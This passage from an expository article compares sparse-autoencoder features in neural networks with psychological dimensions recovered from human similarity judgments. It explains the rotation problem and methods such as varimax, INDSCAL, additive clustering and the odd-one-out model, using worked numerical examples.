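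A sparse autoencoder applies this preference to recorded activations. Its encoder computes the feature strengths, z = σ(Wₑh + bₑ), where σ is a ReLU or a similar function. Its decoder then reconstructs the activations as ĥ = Vz + c. Each column of V is a learned direction, and the whole set of directions is called the dictionary. In the original design, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, often called an L1 penalty, favours codes with few active features, and λ sets the balance between the two. The directions have a fixed length of 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. A common alternative, TopK, replaces the L1 penalty by keeping only the k largest strengths for each input and setting the rest to zero.

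Rotation can change a sum of absolute values, but not the sum of squares used in weight decay. The absolute values of the point (1, 0) add up to 1, and rotating it by 45° to (0.71, 0.71) raises the sum to 1.41. For the cow, weasel, lion and mouse in the earlier table, the absolute values add up to 8 on the size and fierceness axes and 8.49 on the rotated axes. No rotation gives a total below 8, so a sparsity penalty would select size and fierceness.

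If we add a second lion, however, the totals become 12 and 11.31, so the penalty is now lower for overall formidability and relative fierceness. Sparsity can single out a set of axes, but which set depends on which combinations are common in the data. People might still judge the animals by size and fierceness.

### When sparse codes are unique

Compressed sensing theory gives conditions under which a sparse code is unique. If we know Φ and at most K features are active at once, we can recover their strengths with high probability when M is greater than a constant times K log(N/K). For 100,000 features with 50 active at a time, K log(N/K) is about 380, so a layer with a few thousand units might be wide enough, depending on the constant. In a real network we don't know Φ, so sparse coding has to estimate the directions as well. Under suitable conditions the solution is still unique, up to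 the order and scale of the features.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, combine these ideas into a three-step procedure for finding interpretable features:

1. Begin with a network whose activations are a linear function of the variables that generated the data. Reizinger and colleagues proved that a classifier has this property if its training loss is as low as possible and the data meet certain assumptions.
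2. Use sparse coding to undo the linear function and recover the variables.
3. Check that the recovered features are interpretable, since the true variables are not available for comparison.

The theorem used in step 1 goes further than Roeder and colleagues' result because it relates a network to the variables behind the data, not just to another network. Klindt and colleagues also report some direct evidence of linearity. An image network's activations for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball were close to the sum of its activations for each alone. Across ten such examples, the effect was statistically significant for the activations but not for the raw pixels. This supports the idea that features add, but doesn't show that the layer contains more features than units.

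Murphy and colleagues (2012) showed why the choice of axes matters even when it hardly affects predictions. Sparse word embeddings predicted human behaviour and brain scans about as well as embeddings from singular value decomposition (SVD). But when people had to spot the word that didn't belong in a group otherwise drawn from one dimension, their precision was 92% with the sparse embeddings and 46% with the SVD embeddings.

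The steps don't yet fit together completely. The theorem behind step 1 requires as many units as underlying variables, while superposition implies fewer units than variables. The theorem also assumes dense variables, whereas step 2 needs sparse ones. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both gaps.

In practice, a sparse autoencoder may not find the sparsest code. Finding it exactly is computationally hard, and an encoder that takes one weighted sum and applies a ReLU is too simple to find the best code in every case. Step 3 is also difficult, because what seems interpretable depends on context. For example, the odd one out among "apple", "orange" and "android" is "android" if the topic is fruit, but "orange" if the topic is operating systems.

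### Whether repeated training finds the same features

If a sparse autoencoder found the only correct set of features, training it twice on the same activations should give the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed. They paired features across two autoencoders to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same match both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never have a similarity that high.

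Two runs on the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features. Two runs on the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any other run.

Some of the features without a counterpart were easy to interpret. One responded to "the" and other words common in legal language, and a written description of it predicted its activity with a score of 0.91 out of 1. Its nearest match in the other run had a similarity of 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

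Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve). They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the network uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran a larger test, training 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on a middle layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to it, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also compared several autoencoder designs, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

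| Design | Features active per input | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Among the TopK autoencoders, allowing more active features improved the reconstruction but made the features less stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a steeper drop in stability in another set of runs. After training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. This makes sense if sparsity singles out the axes, because allowing more active features weakens the sparsity assumption.

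Researchers may be able to find the unreliable features without many runs. In the same study, six statistics from a single run could distinguish stable from unstable features with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was only 0.61 when based solely on how often a feature was active.

The exact percentages depend on how researchers match the features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures, including a simple cosine threshold and Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule.

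Gerasimov and colleagues found that different runs learned different unstable directions, but these directions covered nearly the same subspace, a smaller space within the layer. This suggests that the unstable features are not just noise. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, in which 80 features pointed in varied directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs. This is the rotation problem on a smaller scale, since the data determine the plane but not the axes within it. The simulation shows that this ambiguity can cause instability, but not that it explains every unstable feature in a real network.

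More training doesn't entirely solve the problem either. In the main GPT-2 experiment, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

Other results from Gerasimov and colleagues support the view that the learned features are real. Removing stable features from the reconstruction damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features largely disappeared, although automatic tests still rated many of the remaining features as interpretable. Stability therefore reflects something the language model has learned, and a convincing description of a feature is, by itself, weak evidence that the model learned it. Klindt and colleagues defend the view differently, arguing that sparse autoencoders may disagree because they are imperfect at sparse coding, even if a unique set of features exists.

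Some researchers want to make stability an explicit goal. In *Position* (2025), Song and colleagues propose a standard score for how well the features of two dictionaries match, where 1 means the dictionaries are essentially the same. They argue that reporting this score would encourage researchers to develop more reliable methods. Gerasimov and colleagues improved stability by pooling features from many runs, keeping those that recurred most often and briefly retraining the resulting dictionary, which then reconstructed the activations almost as well as a standard one.

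A method that singles out one set of features must find the same set every time, but this doesn't show that the features are the right ones. Principal components are usually consistent, yet similar dimensions found in McClelland and colleagues' mammal data were hard to interpret.

### Dictionary size and basic units

Even if every run produced the same features, those features would still depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether the learned features are canonical, meaning unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

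One test of completeness was to add features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2. If a feature duplicates something in the smaller dictionary, adding it should make the reconstruction worse, because the same information counts twice. If it carries new information, the reconstruction should improve, as it did for many features. A dictionary of 1,536 features contained 657 with no close match in a dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

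To test whether features can be broken down, one study trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions learned by a first. The second autoencoder described each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones, drawn from a set of 2,304. For example, the direction for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model chose the matching feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

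Sparsity itself encourages such compound features. A network that represents three colours and three shapes needs only six features, but each coloured shape activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and activate only one at a time. The second lion in the earlier example had the same effect, because it made a combined axis give a sparser description than two separate ones.

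Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives the true features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their purpose. But the evidence for simpler parts is incomplete, because the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. A compound feature can also be psychologically real, since people have concepts of both Einstein and scientists. Dictionaries of different sizes contain different candidates for a one-to-one match, and sparsity alone doesn't determine which of them people use.

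### What interventions add

Researchers can also test a direction by adding some amount of it to a layer's activations, or removing it, and seeing how the output changes. This can show whether later layers use the direction, which a correlation can't.

If an output adds the layer's units for size and fierceness, raising either unit by 1 raises the output by 1. On the rotated axes, raising overall formidability by 1 raises the output by 1.41, and changing relative fierceness has no effect. These interventions show that the output depends on formidability and not on relative fierceness, but they don't show that the rotated axes are the only valid ones. An intervention adds the same numbers to the activations whichever axes we use to describe it, so both descriptions predict its effects equally well. The interventions also don't show whether people judge animals by formidability or by size and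 fierceness separately, because they changed only the network.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims about language models, sets out what each kind of evidence supports. Its main example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. If activations in some layer predict refusal, a researcher can conclude that the information is present there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can also conclude that they affect refusal on the prompts tested. This doesn't show that the model has no other refusal mechanism, or that the same change would work on new kinds of prompt. The paper also cites cases in which a readout predicts a behaviour accurately but changing activations along the same direction doesn't reliably control it.

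Controlled changes can better identify features if they affect different ones at different times. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of examples that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If its assumptions hold, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. However, it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two change together in every pair of texts.

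## Why human judgments leave psychological dimensions open

Matching a network's features to psychological ones also requires a definite list of psychological features. Psychologists encountered the rotation problem in their own data in the 1930s, and most of their solutions, like those for networks, depend on assumptions that can't be fully tested against the data.

### From similarity judgments to a map

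Multidimensional scaling turns judgments about pairs of stimuli into a map on which similar stimuli are close together. In *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks*, the judgments came from timed visual searches rather than ratings. Sixteen people saw displays of one object among copies of another and pressed a key to show which side the odd one was on. The researchers defined the distance between the two objects as 1 divided by the response time, so a pair that takes half a second is four times as far apart as a pair that takes two seconds. They measured all 496 pairs of 32 objects and fitted a two-dimensional map.

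The classical version of the method has three steps:

1. Estimate a distance for every pair of stimuli.
2. Square the distances, subtract the mean of each row and each column, add back the overall mean, and multiply by −½. The result, B, is a table of inner products measured from the centre of the map.
3. Find coordinates X, with one row per stimulus, such that XXᵀ is as close as possible to B.

Suppose people's judgments put the cow and the weasel 2.83 apart, the lion and the mouse also 2.83 apart, and every other pair of these animals 2 apart. Every row of squared distances then has a mean of 4. The entry in B for cow and weasel is −½ × (8 − 4 − 4 + 4) = −2, and the entry for cow and lion is 0. The map that fits these distances has the four animals at the corners of a square, with the cow opposite the weasel and the lion opposite the mouse.

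The distances do not determine the square's orientation. If X solves step 3, so does XQ for any rotation Q, because a rotation preserves inner products. The axes could run along the sides of the square, as size and fierceness, or along its diagonals, as overall formidability and relative fierceness. More careful measurement would not help, since even exact distances fit both descriptions. Software usually draws the first axis in the direction of greatest spread, but that is a convention, and here the spread is the same in every direction.

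### Factor analysis and the search for simple axes

Factor analysis has the same problem. It explains the correlations between many measurements, such as exam scores, by a few hidden factors. The table of loadings, L, has one row per test and one column per factor, and shows how strongly each test depends on each factor. If the factors are uncorrelated, the model's correlations between different tests are the entries of LLᵀ. Rotating the loadings leaves them unchanged:

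(LQ)(LQ)ᵀ = LQQᵀLᵀ = LLᵀ

The table below gives invented loadings for seven tests, three of which are sets of mathematical word problems.

| Test | Verbal, mathematical | General, mathematical minus verbal |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | (0.8, 0) | (0.57, −0.57) |
| Reading | (0.6, 0) | (0.42, −0.42) |
| Algebra | (0, 0.8) | (0.57, 0.57) |
| Geometry | (0, 0.6) | (0.42, 0.42) |
| Word problems (three tests) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.85, 0) |

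Both sets of loadings imply that vocabulary has a correlation of 0.48 with reading and with each set of word problems, and 0 with algebra. So one psychologist could report a verbal and a mathematical ability, while another could report a general ability and a tendency to be better at mathematics than at language. If the factors may be correlated, as the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone allowed, any invertible recombination of them will fit.

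Thurstone proposed choosing the axes that give what he called simple structure, roughly as many zero loadings as possible. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) quotes his surprise that so plausible an idea met "a storm of protest from the statisticians". Thurstone judged the result by eye. If simple structure exists, a plot of the loadings on any two factors shows most points near the origin or in two streaks, and the axes should run along the streaks. If the points fill a circle evenly, he wrote, the plot "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

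In 1958 Henry Kaiser replaced this judgment with a formula called varimax. In its raw form, varimax picks the rotation that maximises

v = Σ [mean of ℓ⁴ − (mean of ℓ²)²]

Here ℓ is a loading, the means run over the tests, and the sum runs over the factors. Each bracket is the variance of one factor's squared loadings, which is high when some loadings are large and the rest are near zero. For the seven tests, v is 0.089 on the verbal and mathematical axes and 0.075 on the general and difference axes, so varimax gives the verbal and mathematical axes.

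An older rule, quartimax, drops the second term and maximises the sum of the fourth powers. Its totals are 1.86 and 2.09, so it selects the general axis. The two rules define simplicity slightly differently and yield different abilities from the same correlations. The result also depends on which tests the researcher includes. Adding three more sets of word problems with the same loadings does not change the students' abilities, but it changes the varimax scores to 0.064 and 0.072, so varimax also switches to the general axis.

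The main objection to treating rotated factors as parts of the mind is that a rule for simplicity finds the tidiest description of a set of tests, which the mind need not use. The statisticians' more basic objection was that if the factors are Gaussian, every rotation fits equally well, as Anderson and Rubin proved in 1956. The data therefore don't single out a rotation for varimax to estimate.

Rohe and Zeng reply that real factors are often not Gaussian. If the factors are independent and have heavier tails than a Gaussian, varimax can recover them up to order and sign, for the same reason that independent component analysis can. They measure how heavy the tails are by kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable's deviations from its mean divided by the square of its variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and varimax works only if the factors' kurtosis is higher. They prove that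 any variable that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time has a kurtosis above 3. For example, a property present in one object in ten has a kurtosis of about 8.1. On this view, Thurstone's streaks were evidence that the data could determine the axes.

The reply works best when the factors are far from Gaussian. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a sample size that guarantees varimax finds the right rotation. As the factors' kurtosis approaches 3, the Gaussian value, halving the excess over 3 quadruples this sample size, though a smaller sample might also be enough. The reply also assumes that the factors are independent. Verbal and mathematical ability may well not be, and varimax could then find axes that correspond to neither.

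### Using differences between people

Instead of choosing the simplest axes, a researcher can look for behaviour that changes when the axes do. One source of such behaviour is disagreement between people. Earlier studies usually averaged everyone's similarity judgments and treated individual differences as noise. The INDSCAL method, which J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang published in 1970, assumes that people share the same axes but give them different importance. The distance between stimuli j and k for person i is

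dᵢⱼₖ = √(Σₜ wᵢₜ(xⱼₜ − xₖₜ)²)

where xⱼₜ is the position of stimulus j on axis t, and wᵢₜ is the weight that person i gives to that axis. In effect, each person stretches or shrinks a common map along its axes, and ignores an axis whose weight is 0.

Stretching a square parallel to a side gives a rectangle, and stretching it along a diagonal gives a diamond. The table shows how such stretching changes the distances between the four animals for three imaginary people, who each give every axis a weight of 1 or 4.

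| Pair | Equal weights | Size weighted 4, fierceness 1 | Formidability weighted 4, relative fierceness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow and mouse | 2 | 4 | 3.16 |
| Weasel and mouse | 2 | 2 | 3.16 |
| Cow and weasel | 2.83 | 4.47 | 2.83 |
| Lion and mouse | 2.83 | 4.47 | 5.66 |

The first person's judgments fit either set of axes. The second person's fit only size and fierceness, because no weights on formidability and relative fierceness can make the cow further from the mouse than the weasel is. INDSCAL will recover size and fierceness if everyone in a study resembles one of the first two people, and formidability and relative fierceness if everyone resembles the first or the third.

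To fit the model, Carroll and Chang divided the unknowns into three sets, two for the stimuli and one for the weights. They held two sets fixed, estimated the third by ordinary regression, and repeated this for each set in turn until the estimates stopped changing. In a 2016 commentary for the Psychometric Society, Willem Heiser describes the unique orientation of the axes as one of the strong points Carroll and Chang stressed. He also notes that C. B. Horan had proposed the same model of distance in a paper submitted in 1964.

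INDSCAL's axes are unique only if, for every pair of axes, at least two people weight them in different proportions. Otherwise the pair can still rotate. The model also assumes that everyone judges by the same axes. If one person judges by size and fierceness and another by formidability and relative fierceness, no single set of axes is right for both. A poor fit could reveal this, but a researcher who trusts the axes because they are unique might not notice. Still, of the older remedies, INDSCAL makes the most use of human behaviour, since people's disagreements ruled out the rotated axes in the example.

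### Discrete features

Additive clustering, which Roger Shepard and Phipps Arabie introduced in the 1970s, assumes that each stimulus either has a feature or lacks it. The similarity between stimuli i and j is

sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖfᵢₖfⱼₖ + c

where fᵢₖ is 1 if stimulus i has feature k and 0 otherwise, wₖ is the feature's positive weight, and c is a constant. If being African has a weight of 3 and being French-speaking a weight of 2, and c is 0, then Senegal has a similarity of 3 with Kenya and 2 with France, while Kenya and France have a similarity of 0. Features can overlap in any way, unlike the branches of a tree. The model is a special case of Tversky's contrast model in which only shared features count.

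Most rotations are impossible here because they would turn the ones and zeros into other numbers. But different lists of features can still explain the same judgments. If people give every pair among cow, goat and sheep a similarity of 3, all three animals may share one feature with a weight of 3. Each pair may instead share a separate feature of that weight, or there may be no features, only a constant of 3 added to every pair. Researchers usually prefer shorter lists, which is another rule of simplicity. Finding the best list is also a hard search problem, and practical algorithms aren't guaranteed to find it.

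The assumption that features are discrete fits nationality better than size. Nested features could represent size, as they did loudness in Tversky's example, but it is hard to believe that people have a separate feature for each small increase in size.

### Distances and attention that depend on the axes

Rotating the axes leaves distances unchanged only if they are Euclidean (straight-line) distances. City-block distance is the sum of the differences on each axis. On the size and fierceness axes, the city-block distance from the cow is 2 to the mouse and 4 to the weasel. On the rotated axes, both distances are 2.83. If people's judgments follow the city-block rule, they can therefore be evidence for one set of axes over another.

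In his 1987 paper on generalization, Shepard linked each rule to a kind of dimension. Judgments tend to follow the city-block rule for separable dimensions, which people can easily consider one at a time, such as a shape's size and orientation. They tend to follow the Euclidean rule for integral dimensions, which people perceive as a whole, such as the lightness and saturation of a colour.

The conclusion still depends on knowing the rule. Suppose people judged distance by only the larger of the two differences. On the rotated axes, the larger difference is 1.41 between the cow and the mouse, and 2.83 between the cow and the weasel. Multiplying these by 1.41 gives 2 and 4, the city-block distances on size and fierceness. With two dimensions, this equivalence holds for every pair of points. Similarity data that fit size and fierceness perfectly under the city-block rule will therefore also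 fit formidability and relative fierceness perfectly under the larger-difference rule.

Researchers can use selective attention to test whether people have special axes, without assuming a formula for distance. In a method associated with the psychologist Wendell Garner, people sort stimuli as fast as they can by one property while another varies at random. If the irrelevant variation doesn't slow them down, they can attend to the first property alone. A researcher could ask people to sort the same animals by size, then by overall formidability. If variation in fierceness didn't slow the first task, but variation in fierceness relative to size slowed the second, then size and fierceness would be special axes, and the rotated axes would not be equivalent to them. For integral dimensions, people may show interference whichever axes the researcher chooses, and they may have no special axes there.

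Attention experiments also rest on assumptions. The features that people can attend to on request may not be the ones they use when judging similarity freely, and people may respond faster to a property because they have practised using it. Instructions can separate broad kinds of information. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, for example, different groups judged the same 190 objects by their visible properties, by their uses, or by the places where one would find them. But researchers have to choose the properties in advance, so this method can't reveal a dimension they haven't thought of.

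### The odd-one-out method

The best-known modern method tries to discover dimensions without suggesting any to participants. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, showed people three photographs at a time, without captions, and asked which object was least like the other two. The photographs came from a set of 1,854 objects. The third object in each set of three gives a context for comparing the other two. For example, a tomato may go with a lipstick because both are red, or with a rock because people can throw both.

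Their model, called SPoSE, gives each object a list of numbers, x. The similarity of two objects is the inner product of their lists, Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ. Choosing an odd one out is the same as choosing the most similar pair, and the probability of choosing objects i and j from i, j and k is

exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

Suppose the tomato scores 1.5 on redness and 0.5 on suitability for throwing, the lipstick scores 1 and 0, and the rock scores 0 and 1. The similarities are 1.5 for tomato and lipstick, 0.5 for tomato and rock, and 0 for lipstick and rock. The model predicts that people will pick the rock as the odd one out 63% of the time, the lipstick 23% and the tomato 14%.

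These probabilities depend only on inner products, so the choice model leaves the axes as free as multidimensional scaling does. Two further assumptions restrict the axes. No value may be negative, so that a value can represent how much of a property an object has, and training includes an L1 penalty, as in a sparse autoencoder, to favour lists with many zeros. Non-negativity rules out the 45° rotation of the four animals, because it would give the cow a value of −1.41. If every animal were at least moderately large and fierce, small rotations would keep all the values positive, and only the penalty would favour one set of axes over another.

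Zheng and colleagues fitted the model to 1,450,119 judgments, about 0.14% of the more than a billion possible triplets. They began with 90 dimensions, and the penalty shrank 41 of them almost to nothing, leaving 49. The model predicted 63.7% of choices on new triplets. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and because people disagree, no model could exceed about 67.3%. The researchers also collected judgments on every possible triplet of 48 objects. A model trained without any triplet containing two of these objects predicted the similarities between them with a correlation of 0.90.

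Most of the dimensions recurred in eleven more runs from different random starts. Each run produced between 47 and 50 dimensions, and on average 38.75 of them matched between two runs with a correlation of at least 0.8. So about a fifth of the dimensions in a typical run had no close match in another, even with the same data and assumptions.

People also labelled most of the dimensions easily and consistently, with names such as "food-related" and "red", according to *How the mind sees the world* (Riesenhuber, 2020), a commentary on a fuller study of the 49 dimensions that Hebart, Zheng, Pereira and Baker published that year. In another test, participants saw only example images that were high or low on a dimension and rated objects along it. Their ratings predicted how similar people would find pairs of objects. This is stronger evidence than the names because it shows that people can apply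 many of the dimensions to individual objects and that their ratings carry over to another task.

### How the list changes with the data and the method

The L1 penalty that helps fix the axes also affects how many there are. Zheng and colleagues show that it favors merging similar dimensions. If two nearly identical dimensions have values that add up to 10 each, keeping them separate gives a penalty of 20. A single dimension equal to their sum divided by √2 gives almost the same similarities with a penalty of only 14.1. The two dimensions will therefore stay separate only if the judgments provide enough evidence that they differ.

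This seems to have happened when the data grew. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) collected 4.70 million judgments from 12,340 people for *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. They ran the model from 72 random starts and kept the most reliable result, which had 66 dimensions. Many resembled the original 49, but some of the original dimensions had split. For example, plants and the colour green had shared a dimension and now had one each. The larger model was slightly less accurate than the original on held-out choices (64.1% versus 64.6%), but it predicted similarities within categories better.

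A different method reduced the number of dimensions again, to 35. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) combined the same 4.7 million judgments into a table of pairwise similarities, then described the table with non-negative dimensions. The 35 dimensions predicted 63.97% of held-out choices, compared with 64.12% for the 66. A difference of 0.15 points is weak evidence for treating either number as the count of dimensions in the mind. But the shorter list may just be coarser, and the two lists could overlap on most of what people notice.

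Pooling everyone's answers also discards information that could help fix the axes. Hebart and colleagues estimated that a model that treats everyone alike could predict at most about 68% of choices. When the same person saw the same triplet again, the limit was about 86%. The second figure is probably too high, because the repeat came after only 16 to 20 other triplets and people may have remembered their answers. Still, the gap suggests that much of the apparent noise is stable disagreement between people. If they disagree because they weight shared dimensions differently, an odd-one-out model with separate weights for each person could use those differences to help fix the axes, as INDSCAL does, and rely less on sparsity.

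### Two readings of a psychological feature

A realist thinks a fitted dimension estimates something in people's minds that helps cause their judgments. Riesenhuber reads the odd-one-out results this way and concludes that people share a mental representation built on a small number of meaningful dimensions. On this reading, plants and green either are or are not separate dimensions in people's minds, and the model with 49 dimensions is wrong about which.

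An instrumentalist treats a dimension as a useful coordinate for predicting judgments, without claiming that the mind contains it. On this view, the lists of 35 and 66 dimensions don't conflict, because they can describe the same judgments at different levels of detail. Thurstone partly shared this view. In *The Vectors of Mind* (1935), he regarded scientific constructs as human inventions, but he also hoped that factor analysis would isolate people's primary abilities.

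Some evidence that seems to favour the realist doesn't show which axes are right. Accurate predictions support the similarities between objects, which any rotation of the axes would preserve. Brain data can have the same limitation. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* used the 66 dimensions to predict brain responses to pictures of objects. Predictions from weighted sums of the dimensions would be just as accurate after any invertible recombination. Names are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a mixture of dimensions can have a name too, as "formidable" does for a mixture of "large" and "fierce".

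The best evidence that dimensions are psychologically real is behaviour that would differ if the axes were different. Size and fierceness have a stronger claim to be psychological features if people can give differences along one axis more weight, can attend to one while ignoring the other, and keep doing so with new animals and new tasks. Where nobody has looked for such effects, or where the dimensions are integral (hard to attend to separately), it is safer to treat the dimensions only as a useful way to describe and predict judgments. On that reading, a dimension from the odd-one-out method is a feature only relative to the stimuli, the choice model and the preference for sparse, non-negative values. A network unit that matches it might have no counterpart on another list of dimensions that predicts people's choices equally well.

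## Fitting network features to human judgments

Similarity judgments alone don't determine which psychological axes people use, and a layer's units are only one possible set of axes for describing its activations. Any method that links the judgments to the activations therefore has to make an assumption about the axes for at least one of them. The simplest method treats the network's units as the axes and estimates how much each one matters to people's judgments.

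### Giving each unit a weight

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, collected the ratings that Jha and colleagues later used. They assembled six sets of 120 photographs and asked online participants to rate the similarity of every pair within a set from 0 to 10. Each set has 7,140 pairs, and each pair received ten ratings, for a total of 428,400 ratings.

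They compared the average ratings with the activations of several image classifiers. Let F be the activation matrix after they standardised the activations. If every unit counts equally, the network's similarity matrix is FFᵀ. To improve the match, they gave each unit its own weight:

S = FWFᵀ

W is a diagonal matrix with one weight per unit. The predicted similarity of photographs i and j is therefore Σ wₖfᵢₖfⱼₖ, which is the additive clustering formula with activations in place of ones and zeros. The weights can be estimated by ordinary regression. Because there are thousands of weights, Peterson and colleagues added a penalty on the squared weights to limit overfitting.

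The table shows the share of variance in people's ratings (R²) that the best network, VGG, explained.

| Photographs | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new pairs | Fitted weights, new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Various | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

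In the "new pairs" test, the weights were fitted to other pairs containing the same photographs as the test pairs. The last column is a stricter control in which no photograph appears in both the fitting and the test. Every set still improves, but by much less. For automobiles, the gain falls from 0.28 to 0.07.

Peterson and colleagues also tested the fitted similarities on a task other than rating. They sorted new photographs into categories by either the original or the fitted similarities, and asked people to learn the categories by trial and error. People did better with categories based on the fitted similarities. This is good evidence that the fit captured something about how people see the photographs. But the categories depended only on similarities, so the experiment doesn't show which axes people use.

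The weights did not transfer from one kind of object to another. Weights fitted to animals explained only 11% of the variance for fruits and 2% for furniture. In all 30 pairings of a fitting set with a different test set, the fitted weights did worse than equal weights. Peterson and colleagues expected this, because each set covers a small part of the space of images and so can be used to estimate the value of only a few features. People may also attend to different properties when they compare fruits than when they compare animals. In either case, a unit's weight is not a fixed measure of how much the unit matters to people.

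A single set of weights fitted to all six sets together raised the variance explained from 30% to 60%. Peterson and colleagues also report that weights fitted to any five sets predicted the sixth with an R² between 0.53 and 0.63. These last figures are hard to accept as described, because the score for fruits is 0.63, while weights fitted to fruits themselves reached only 0.53. The lowest score comes from leaving out animals, the easiest set to predict, so the scores may measure fit to the five sets, not prediction of the sixth.

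### Why diagonal weights depend on the axes

Suppose people weight size by 4 and fierceness by 1 when they judge similarity. The cow, at (2, 0), and the lion, at (2, 2), then have a similarity of 4 × 2 × 2 = 16. The weasel, at (0, 2), and the lion have a similarity of 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. A layer with one unit for size and one for fierceness can reproduce these numbers with a diagonal W.

In a layer with the rotated units, the cow and the weasel come out equally similar to the lion whatever weights the two units have. The lion scores 0 on relative fierceness, so only overall formidability contributes to its similarities, and the cow and the weasel score the same on overall formidability.

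A full W removes the difference between the two layers. It has a weight for each pair of different units as well as for each unit. On the rotated axes, entries of 2.5 on the diagonal and −1.5 off it give 16 and 4 again. In general, if an invertible matrix A recombines the units, a matching change to W cancels it:

(FAᵀ)(A⁻¹)ᵀWA⁻¹(AFᵀ) = FWFᵀ

Using a full W therefore requires no assumption about which axes are right. Samuel Gershman and Joshua Tenenbaum had used one in 2015 to model the similarity of phrases. But for 4,096 units, a full symmetric W has about 8.4 million separate weights, and each set of photographs has only 7,140 pairs to fit them to. Peterson and colleagues chose the diagonal version because it needs less data. They assumed that the transformation was as simple as possible and did not present the diagonal form as a finding about the units.

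In principle, a diagonal W could provide such a finding, much as differences between people fix the axes in INDSCAL. A researcher could rotate the activations at random, fit new diagonal weights and see whether the predictions get worse. Peterson and colleagues did not run this test. Jha and colleagues came closest when they fitted diagonal weights to the first 64 principal components of the same layer. For animals, R² was 0.47, compared with 0.74 for the units. But this comparison changes both the axes and the number of weights, which falls from 4,096 to 64, so the units' advantage may have nothing to do with their direction.

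Even the proper test might show little, because a diagonal W is less restrictive than it looks when a layer has many redundant units. If a layer has units for size, fierceness and their sum, three diagonal weights can reproduce any full W on size and fierceness. By the same reasoning, 4,096 units with sufficiently varied directions could reproduce any full W on a space of 90 dimensions. A good fit could then come from the units collectively, even if no single unit tracked a property that people use.

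Peterson and colleagues also allowed weights to be negative. If a unit has a negative weight, two photographs count as less similar when they activate it in the same way. Such a unit is hard to interpret as a feature that people notice two things have in common.

### A few directions in place of 4,096 units

Jha and colleagues replaced the diagonal weights with a small matrix B, which turns the 4,096 activations for a photograph, f, into a shorter list, Bf. The predicted similarity of two photographs is the inner product of their lists:

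ŝᵢⱼ = (Bfᵢ)ᵀ(Bfⱼ) = fᵢᵀBᵀBfⱼ

This amounts to a full W equal to BᵀB, with a limit on the number of dimensions it can use. Jha and colleagues varied that number from 1 to 64 and fitted B to the ratings, with a penalty on the sum of B's squared entries, ‖B‖².

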